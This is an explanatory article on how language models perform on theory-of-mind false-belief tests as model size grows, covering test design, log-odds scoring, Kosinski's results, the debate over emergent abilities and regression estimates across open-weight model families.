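# Theory of Mind in Language Models: How It Changes with Model Size and What That Shows about Reasoning Limits

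## What the tests measure and what model size means

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. In an everyday example from OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, someone sees a woman searching her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in an article whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and developmental psychologists soon asked the same about children. In the past decade researchers have asked it about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

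Language models have grown enormously, and larger ones do better on many kinds of test. Whether theory of mind improves in the same way matters partly for practical reasons. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) note in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that results on theory of mind tests could affect how people interpret or control deception and persuasion by models. Applied to a model, "theory of mind" refers to measured performance and implies nothing about inner experience. Even that performance needs careful interpretation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a model can match people's answers without computing them the way people do.

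### Maxi's chocolate

Much of the evidence comes from the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells one version of it. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue kitchen cupboard, and Maxi goes to the playground. While he is out, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The test-taker must say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

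Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he does not know that the chocolate has moved. The story works as a test only if his belief is false. If it were true, a child could answer correctly by naming the place where the chocolate is, without considering Maxi.

Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine with two such stories. According to their abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Poor memory explains few of the 4–6-year-olds' errors, since they had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of those cases.

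Later work confirmed the pattern but moved the ages a little. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children are right half the time at 44 months. Younger children tend to name the place where the object really is, rather than guessing. They are wrong more than 80% of the time at 30 months and stay reliably below chance until about 41 months. From about 48 months, children are reliably above chance.

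Researchers create the other tests by making small changes to the story. In the true-belief control, Maxi watches from the kitchen doorway as his mother puts the chocolate in the green cupboard before he leaves, so he will look for it there. This control is important for language models because they may have read thousands of stories in which the character is mistaken. A model that always answers as if the character were wrong would get every false-belief story right and every control wrong. A model that always names the chocolate's real location would do the opposite. Both would average 50% over the two kinds of story, the same as random guessing.

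The question can also state or imply that Maxi has a belief. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the..." is an explicit knowledge cue because it mentions his belief. "Maxi looks for the chocolate in the..." is an implicit one because the reader must infer the belief behind the action. The choice of verb affects language models far more than children, for whom Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between asking where the character will look and asking what he thinks.

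In a second-order task, children must work out what one person believes about another person's belief. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, describe a chocolate story similar to Maxi's, in which the absent character passes the window and sees the move, but the person moving the chocolate does not notice him. If Maxi saw the move this way, he would know about the green cupboard, but his mother would not know that he knew. The correct answer to where she thinks he will look would then be the blue cupboard. Children become able to answer such questions one to three years after they pass first-order tasks.

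Wrong answers to second-order questions are harder to interpret. A child who says "green" may be reporting where the chocolate is, or may have worked out what Maxi believes and stopped there. Arslan and colleagues separated the two errors with a story in which someone else later moves the chocolate to a third place without either character knowing. They tested 72 children aged five and six. Only 17% of the answers were right, but 65% of the wrong ones were the first-order answer, so most wrong answers came from children who had considered what one character believed but not what the other thought that character believed.

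### The 192 passages

Famous stories make poor tests for language models, which may have been trained on both the stories and the answers. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote new ones for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, and several later studies of model size use the same set. The set contains 192 passages, made up of 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one scenario, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Anna then moves the book from the box to the basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

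The 16 versions come from four two-way choices. Sean either knows of the move or does not, and the cue is either explicit or implicit. The other two choices are which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last. Each location appears exactly twice, and the basket's second mention comes from the sweater, which plays no part in the plot.

The stories are balanced so that a model scores only 50% if it simply favours the container mentioned first, most recently or most often. On an unbalanced set, such a habit could look like an understanding of what Sean believes. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Trott and colleagues tested, did favour the starting location when the passage mentioned it first. To check whether the scenarios had leaked into training data, Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data used for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of an openly published model, and found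 none of the scenarios.

All 12 scenarios in the set share one plot, in which an object moves and someone does or does not see it. A model could learn that plot well and still fail on other kinds of misunderstanding.

For a human baseline, the researchers recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one passage, supplied the missing word, and then answered two check questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got at least one check wrong, along with a few others. Of the 613 who remained, 82.7% completed the sentence correctly. Later studies plot their models against this result as "human accuracy of about 83%". The figure covers true-belief and false-belief passages together, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite it as a score on false-belief questions alone.

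That figure depends on which responses are excluded. If the people who failed the checks stay in, and only answers naming neither location are dropped, human accuracy falls to 73.1%. GPT-3's 74.5% is slightly above this figure but below the stricter one. Trott and colleagues prefer the stricter count as the better estimate for attentive readers. That seems right, since the test doesn't really measure reasoning about beliefs in someone who cannot say where the book ended up. Still, a gap of a few points between a model and "human level" on this set should not be given much weight.

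### From probabilities to a score

At each step a language model produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers can therefore give it the unfinished sentence and compare how likely it finds each location. The usual measure is the log-odds score:

log-odds = log₂ ( p(start location) / p(end location) )

In an invented example, a model that has read the passage in which Sean was away might give "box" a probability of 0.40 and "basket" 0.10. The score ignores the remaining 0.50, which goes to other words. The ratio is 4, so the score is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2. A positive score means that the model gives the start location a higher probability than the end location, a negative score means the reverse, and zero means the two are equal. Some studies use a different base, which changes the unit but not the sign.

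To turn scores into right and wrong answers, Rivière and colleagues count anything above 0 as correct when the character's belief is false, and anything at or below 0 as correct when it is true. Here are two invented models on the same pair of passages:

| Model | Passage | p(box) | p(basket) | Log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sean was away | 0.40 | 0.10 | +2 | right |
| A | Sean watched | 0.15 | 0.30 | −1 | right |
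| B | Sean was away | 0.40 | 0.10 | +2 | right |
| B | Sean watched | 0.30 | 0.15 | +1 | wrong |

Model B chooses the box both times, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. But its score for the box falls when Sean has seen the move. Sean's knowledge has some effect on the model's predictions, but not enough to change the answer. Researchers call this effect sensitivity to the character's knowledge. They test for it separately from accuracy, and a model can have one without much of the other.

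People in the 2022 experiment typed a word of their own, whereas the score compares two words that the researchers chose in advance. When Trott and colleagues instead used whichever word GPT-3 gave the highest probability, its accuracy was only about one point lower, at 73.4%.

### Parameters, tokens and stages of training

A model's "size" here means its number of parameters, the numerical weights set during training, usually counted in billions (B). The largest version of GPT-3 has about 175B. Size differs from the amount of training text, which developers count in tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

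Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters after each batch to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been specifically trained to answer requests. Post-training then changes how the model responds. Developers may train it on examples of instructions and good replies, or have people rate its outputs and train it towards the ones they prefer. For reasoning models, they also train the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

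Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, less than 1% as many. The effects of post-training can still be disproportionately large, as an example from GPT-3 shows below.

Much of the expectation that bigger models will be better rests on scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to models that already exist, that relates a model's average error in predicting the next token to its size, its training tokens or the computation spent on it. The typical form is a power law:

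error ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in size removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were 15%, an error of 100 would fall to 85 after one tenfold increase and to about 72 after two. The improvement is predictable, but each step requires adding more parameters than the last.

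Trott and colleagues mention scaling laws when discussing their finding that the largest GPT-3 models did best on the 192 passages. But these laws describe error averaged over all kinds of text, and very little of that text depends on what a character knows. Accuracy on false-belief stories could follow the general curve, lag far behind it, or stay flat for a long stretch and then rise. Researchers have to test models of different sizes to find out which happens.

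### Which comparisons isolate size

Such tests need models of known size. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that most providers of closed models do not disclose the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or whether and how they tuned the model to follow instructions. The GPT-3 sizes in the 2022 paper were estimates by an outside research group, EleutherAI. OpenAI has also since withdrawn text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that produced the 74.5% result, so nobody can run that experiment again.

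Open-weight models avoid these problems because their developers publish the weights. Many come in families, which are sets of models from one developer that differ in size but share much of their design and training method. The OLMo Team's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family with 7B, 13B and 32B models. The team released the weights, training data and code, along with thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. If the 13B model does better than the 7B model, size is a plausible reason because the two are so similar in other ways. But models in a family can also differ in how many tokens they were trained on, and three sizes provide very few points for fitting a curve. The 2026 study by Trott and colleagues therefore combined 41 models from five families and used regression to estimate the effects of size, training tokens and instruction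 tuning separately.

Successive commercial releases give a much weaker comparison, because a company may change the size, the data and the post-training all at once without saying which. For example, the base GPT-3 model, davinci, chose the right location on 60.4% of the passages, and text-davinci-002 did so on 73.4%. Both have about 175B parameters by the estimates the researchers used, but text-davinci-002 had extra training to follow instructions. The 13-point gain therefore came from training, not size, though on a chart of scores by release date it would look like the benefit of a bigger model.

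The 2026 study relies on open-weight families and acknowledges that this leaves out the most advanced closed models, which might well do better on the task. The clearest evidence about size therefore comes from models of at most a few tens of billions of parameters, much smaller than the systems most people use.

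## How scoring makes progress look smooth or sudden

In early 2023, language models appeared to have acquired theory of mind in about three years. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. Those published before 2020 solved almost none. Davinci-001, the first version of GPT-3, solved about 40%, a performance Kosinski compared to that of children aged three and a half. Davinci-002 solved 70%, davinci-003 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

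In June and November 2023, Kosinski corrected some of the stories and added true-belief controls, as reviewers had asked. The same model, davinci-003, then solved 20% of the tasks instead of 90%.

### Forty tasks of sixteen prompts

Kosinski's revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023; final version in PNAS, November 2024), tests 11 models on 40 tasks. Half the tasks involve an object that moves, like Maxi's chocolate, and half involve a container with a misleading label. In one of the label tasks, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models were trained on data collected before September 2021, so they are unlikely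 to have seen the stories.

Each task consists of eight short stories. One is the false-belief story and three are true-belief controls. In the three controls for Sam's story, she looks into the bag first, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn and she believes it. The other four repeat these stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each story, the model completes two sentences, one about what is really in the bag and one about what Sam believes, for a total of 16 prompts per task and 640 in all. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 right.

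| Model | Parameters | Date | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 XL and the three smaller GPT-3 models | 117M to 6.7B | 2018–2020 | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 175B | January 2022 | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 175B | November 2022 | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 175B | March 2023 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | unknown | June 2023 | 75% |

Parameter count cannot explain the rise from 5% to 20% in this table, because it took place among models that Kosinski lists at the same 175B. *Making sense of transformer success* nevertheless treats the results as a size curve, describing models under 100B as having no theory of mind, GPT-3.5 at 175B as matching a three-year-old, and GPT-4, at "over 1 trillion parameters", as matching a seven-year-old. Kosinski lists GPT-4's size as unknown. The closest thing to a test of size is the set of GPT-3 models from May 2020, which run from 350M to 175B. Kosinski writes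 that the older models failed every task, which would put all of these at zero, including the largest, davinci-001. A 500-fold increase in size therefore made no visible difference under the strict rule.

### Sixteen right answers or nothing

Suppose that a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p, and that its errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of solving a task is p multiplied by itself 16 times:

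chance of solving a task = p^16

Such a model needs a p of about 83% to solve 5% of the tasks, about 90% to solve 20%, and about 98% to solve 75%. The score rises 15 points from davinci-002 to davinci-003 and 55 points from davinci-003 to GPT-4 when counted by tasks, but each rise would be just under 8 points when counted by prompts.

These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent. A model that misunderstands labels in one story will probably misunderstand them in the next, so its errors will cluster in a few tasks and leave more tasks with none. A model that always says "popcorn" instead makes errors in every task, so it gets half the prompts right but never solves a task. Kosinski reports results only for whole tasks, so the real per-prompt accuracies could be higher or lower than these.

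Similar arithmetic helps explain the fall in scores after the revisions. Correcting the stories lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. Before the controls, each task had one pair of stories, the false-belief story and its reversed version. The controls added three more pairs. If all four pairs were equally hard and independent, a model that had solved 60% of the tasks with one pair would solve 0.6^4, or 13%, with four. Davinci-003 did a little better than that, so its second fall is no larger than expected from four times as many questions, and does not by itself show that the model had special trouble with true beliefs.

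GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski takes as a sign that its answers are robust. They are probably more robust than davinci-003's, but much of the contrast between the two models comes from their different starting scores. Because 0.95^4 is 81%, a model that starts at 95% loses only 14 points to the extra questions, while one that starts at 60% loses 47. The two GPT-4 figures also come from different versions of the model, released in March and June 2023.

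Two scores for the same model can differ widely. Text-davinci-002 got 74.5% of Trott and colleagues' 192 passages right but solved 5% of Kosinski's tasks. These results are compatible, because a model that got 74.5% of the belief prompts right and 92% of the prompts about the bag's real contents would solve about 5% of Kosinski's tasks if its errors were independent.

The comparison with children has a similar weakness. Kosinski puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, using averages from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. He notes that his scoring rule is stricter than the ones typically used in studies of people. Under his rule, a child who answered 90% of the prompts correctly would solve only about 19% of the tasks, so the ages he assigns to the models are probably too low.

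### The letter in PNAS

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a response to Kosinski published in PNAS in July 2025, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point to the "sudden jump in performance in newer models" and think it likely that developers had trained or engineered those models to solve theory of mind tasks. To test this, they suggest making the container transparent, so that Sam can see the popcorn and should not be misled by the label. A model that has merely learned the usual pattern would still say "chocolate". They also propose tasks that differ from the published ones in their whole pattern, not just in names and objects. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

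The letter's argument from suddenness is weak, since steady progress on single prompts can produce a sudden jump in tasks solved. Its proposed tests are useful either way, and one of Kosinski's controls closely resembles the first. When Sam looked into the bag before reading the label, GPT-4 still had her report chocolate in 11.5% of 1,000 sampled answers. It never did so with a correct label or a call from the cousin. This tendency to follow the label did not affect the score, because Kosinski graded only the answer GPT-4 gave at its least random setting, which was "popcorn". The result comes from only one story, and other explanations are possible. Tomer Ullman had used transparent containers in altered versions of Kosinski's tasks, and Kosinski had already warned that a model might fail with such containers because it does not understand transparency.

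### The claim that abilities emerge

Kosinski's question about theory of mind is part of a wider dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a chart, performance stays close to chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance.

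"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear only in models above a certain size. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13B parameters, and models in Google's LaMDA family did so below 68B. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at 175B, while Google's PaLM beat chance at 540B. The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM did better than chance with 62B parameters, while LaMDA at 137B and GPT-3 at 175B scored close to chance.

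For false-belief stories, emergence in this sense would mean that all small models score near 50% and that accuracy then rises at a size that could not be predicted from those scores. Kosinski's results roughly fit this pattern, but they cannot confirm that size caused the rise, because accuracy first visibly improves among models of the same size.

Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring could partly explain the jumps. Giving credit only for a complete, exact answer can hide partial progress. For six of the tasks, they measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, and it improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right.

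### Smooth errors and sharp scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that scoring explains most of it. They begin with a scaling law for the error on each token. Under it, the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p(N) = exp( −(N/c)^α )

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, accuracy is approximately

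accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

This is the same calculation as for Kosinski's tasks, with tokens in place of prompts, and it also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. The authors acknowledge this but find that the approximation reproduces the published jumps well.

A hypothetical family of models taking Kosinski's test illustrates the effect. The smallest model guesses, and each tenfold increase in size halves the error (the quantity in the outer brackets of the first formula, without its minus sign).

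| Parameters | Prompts right | Tasks solved | Average out of 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 50% | 0.002% | 0 |
| 1B | 71% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 10B | 84% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 100B | 92% | 25% | 10 |
| 1,000B | 96% | 50% | 20 |

Accuracy on single prompts improves most at the start and then slows, while the number of tasks solved barely changes at first and then climbs faster and faster. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appears between 1B and 10B.

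The last column also shows why the number of tasks matters. The 1B model is much better than a guesser, but it would have about an 85% chance of solving none of 40 tasks. With 4,000 tasks, it would solve about 16, which would make its progress visible.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than jumping. When they still required a perfect answer but added many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

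Multiple-choice scoring creates jumps in a different way. A model gets no credit while the right answer is its second choice and full credit once that answer is its first choice, however small the change in probability. On the 192 passages, the jump happens when the log-odds score crosses zero.

Averaging over many passages reduces this effect. If different passages cross zero at different model sizes, accuracy will rise gradually. It will jump only if many cross at about the same size, which is possible here because the passages share one plot.

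If this account is right, the log-odds score on false-belief stories should improve smoothly with size even where accuracy jumps, and models too small to choose the right container should still show some sensitivity to what the character knows. Studies of open-weight model families on the 192 passages can test this. Kosinski's published results cannot settle it because they do not include a continuous score for each model.

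A jump under one measure can still be real when another measure shows a smooth curve. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of measure also depends on what counts as mastering the task. In the Maxi task, mastery means naming the right cupboard. If a model's probabilities have improved but it still names the wrong cupboard, the improvement matters for forecasting, but the model has not mastered the task.

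### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Some jumps remain when researchers drop the all-or-nothing score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models' performance on 12 tests with their pretraining loss, which is their average error in predicting the next token. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300M to 32B parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text.

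On eight of the tests, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. One of the four is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on subjects from history to law, where accuracy stayed near 25% until that point. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. So scoring answers as right or wrong does not fully explain the change on MMLU. Even so, performance rises gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

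None of the 12 tests involves false beliefs. If false-belief stories behaved like MMLU, both accuracy and log-odds would be flat in weaker models, so testing small models would reveal no early progress. There is some reason to expect the smoother pattern. The eight smooth tests include RACE, where the model answers questions about an article it is given, and HellaSwag, where it picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. A false-belief story also contains everything needed to answer. But Du and colleagues suggest that the four flat tests are harder, and it is unclear how hard stories like the one about Maxi are for language models.

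In these experiments, models with the same loss performed equally well whatever their size, as long as they shared the same data, tokenizer and design. If that holds for false-belief tasks, a small model trained long enough to reach the same loss as a larger one should perform equally well on them. Parameter count would then help only by lowering the loss.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the range of a model family's results by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this misses obvious cases. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a median step of 10, so they score 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is 70 points. Kosinski's sequence of 0%, 5%, 20% and 75% would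 score only 5.

Researchers still disagree about whether progress is smooth or sudden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. The question may have no single answer, since the same models produced both smooth and sudden curves in Du and colleagues' experiments.

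### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse for a while, and then improved again. At first the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly moved. The average began to rise steeply around when performance on the easiest questions started improving again.

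One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this the lowest probability of the four options, 0.18 on average, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if "doesn't" were missing from the question. A model that has learned to recall facts about heat but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

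Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined a question's difficulty by how badly the models below the threshold did on it. If the very smallest models guess at everything, scores on the questions labeled hard must fall before they can rise, and scores on the questions labeled easy must rise first. Still, using only results from models below the threshold, Wu and Lo predicted the later rise on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question answering better than a standard curve did.

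False-belief tests would avoid the sorting problem because their passages are divided into false-belief passages and true-belief controls before any model takes them. If models first learned, as they grew, that characters in such stories are usually mistaken, their accuracy would rise on false-belief passages and fall on the controls, and the average would stay near 50%. Once larger models learned to check whether the character had seen the move, accuracy on the controls would recover and the average would suddenly rise. Plotting the two kinds of passage separately would show accuracy shifting before the average rose. Wu and Lo's six main datasets include no false-belief test, so they don't test this prediction.

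### Many training runs at one size

Every curve so far has one model at each size. A number called the seed sets the random values that training starts from and the random order of the data, so a second run at the same size with a different seed would produce a different model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference can be very large.

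Researchers trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size, and then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably see a jump instead of the gradual change.

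The only real threshold was at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to handle the longer numbers, whatever the seed, while some three-layer models did. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone did not create them.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, erased their final layers, and retrained each one 80 times with different random starting values on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some of the 0.5B models scored near 0% because they had not learned to give answers in multiple-choice form, and the rest scored 25% or above. The 1.5B models all scored around or above 25%. This is weaker evidence than complete training runs would give, and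 much of the split among the 0.5B models reflected answer format more than knowledge.

Their experiment on grammar is closer to the problem of false belief. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler one based on word order. Among six-layer models trained from different random seeds, most learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. Some learned the simpler rule and scored 0%.

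Stories about mistaken characters are similarly ambiguous because they fit both the rule that a character believes what they last saw and the rule that a character is wrong. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, could therefore do equally well on false-belief stories and differ completely on the controls. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Doing so would require many models that differ only in their random seed, but scaling studies usually plot a single run at each size.

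Single runs could be misleading. Suppose, for example, that a small model has a 30% chance of learning the right rule, a medium one 50% and a large one 70%. With one run at each size, about half of all such families would switch cleanly from failure to success at one of the two steps. In 30% of them, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

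## How accuracy changes with parameter count

Testing many models at once reduces the risk that one lucky or unlucky training run distorts the results. Early studies of theory of mind mostly tested only a few models, and their conflicting conclusions reveal little about the effect of size. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) count Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) among those who doubted models' ability, and James Strachan and colleagues (2024) among those who found high competence.

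Trott and colleagues (2026) made the most direct estimate of how parameter count affects accuracy by testing 41 open-weight models on the 192 passages.

### Forty-one models on the same passages

The models belong to the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families and have up to 32B parameters. Twenty-one are instruction-tuned and the rest are base models. On average they chose the right location on 56.4% of the passages, not much better than guessing. OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, both as a base model and after instruction tuning, compared with 82.7% for people.

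The researchers also tested whether each model was sensitive to what the character knows. Fourteen of the 41 models showed statistically significant sensitivity after a correction for the number of tests, and the log-odds scores of all 14 shifted in the right direction.

The regression that Trott and colleagues used to isolate the effect of size has this form:

accuracy = a + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × log₁₀(training tokens) + b₃ × (1 if instruction-tuned, otherwise 0)

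Here b₁ is the expected gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in size when the other two properties stay the same. The estimate is 0.08, or 8 percentage points, so doubling a model's size would add about 2.4 points. The standard error is 0.02, so a gain of anywhere from about 4 to 12 points per tenfold increase is plausible. Neither of the other two coefficients was statistically significant.

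In the regression, size, training tokens and instruction tuning together account for 44% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.44). The rest comes from factors such as model design, the choice of training text and chance.

The range of 4 to 12 points is probably too narrow, because the regression has no term for model family and counts the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model as separate cases. Models from the same family tended to give similar answers, so 41 models from five families provide less information than 41 unrelated models would.

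Larger models also do not always do better. OLMo 2 13B outscored OLMo 2 32B, which is more than twice its size, but this comparison is weak evidence. Even if the 192 passages were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score 6 points higher or lower by chance. The real margin is wider because the passages are variations on only 12 scenarios.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the same family on the same passages and found the opposite order. Averaging the accuracies they report for four equal-sized groups of passages gives 52% for the 1B model, 57% for 7B, 64% for 13B and 73% for 32B, a gain of about 14 points per tenfold increase in size. The two teams calculated word probabilities differently, which may explain the reversal. A less likely explanation is that they used different versions of the models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures come from the end of the main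 pretraining phase, while Trott and colleagues used the released models, which had some further training. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change in performance during the next phase of training.

### The fit to human answers

Larger models also predicted people's answers better. For each passage, Trott and colleagues calculated a human log-odds score from the numbers of people who chose the start and end locations. They measured how much of the variation in these scores each model's log-odds accounted for. The best model, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, accounted for 26%. A tenfold increase in size added about 9 percentage points, and size was again the only one of the three properties with a significant effect.

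A score of 26% is better than it sounds. Only about three people read each passage, so the human scores contain a lot of noise that no model could predict.

Some of the match is also unsurprising, because people respond to whether the character saw the move, and a model that does the same will resemble them even if it has nothing else in common with them. Trott and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's log-odds helped to predict people's individual answers in a regression that already included what the character knew, the wording of the cue and the order of the locations. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls when a prediction improves and rises by 2 for each added predictor. Adding a model's log-odds changed the AIC by between +2 (no improvement) and about −8. A tenfold increase in model size lowered it by a further 1.6 on average. This effect is small and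 its statistical support is weaker (p = 0.03), but it suggests that larger models share some of people's reactions to particular passages. OLMo 2 7B improved the predictions most, although the 13B model answered more accurately.

The reverse test shows that the models' probabilities do not fully capture what people respond to in these stories. For all 41 models, adding whether the character saw the move greatly improved the prediction of people's responses. The likelihood ratio, which measures this improvement in fit, ranged from 124 to 195. A value near zero would have meant that the model had captured the effect.

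### Seven larger models

In an appendix, Trott and colleagues ran the same passages through seven larger models: base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, compared with 14 of the first 41. The difference is partly due to the correction for multiple tests, which is stricter for 41 models than for seven. The lowest likelihood ratio among the 14 was 11.9, while ratios above 6 were enough to reach significance in the group of seven.

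Accuracy ranged from 57.8% for the instruction-tuned Mixtral to 73.4% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, just below the previous high of 74.5% from OLMo 2 13B. The Mixtral result shows that a model can be sensitive to what the character knows and still get more than 40% of passages wrong.

None of the seven larger models captured the human effect either. Their likelihood ratios ranged from 118 to 175, barely lower than those of the smaller models.

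### A second estimate, per billion parameters

Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimated the effect of size from 17 open-weight models in six families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The log-odds score for a passage is a different measure that compares two locations. Each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.07).

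For 10B extra parameters, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A model that was right 60% of the time had odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Its new odds are about 2.47, which corresponds to 71% accuracy.

The gain depends on the starting accuracy. Adding the same 10B parameters would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 62%, from 70% to 79%, or from 90% to 94%. Replacing 0.05 with the ends of the interval gives a range of 60% to 67% for a model that starts at 50%.

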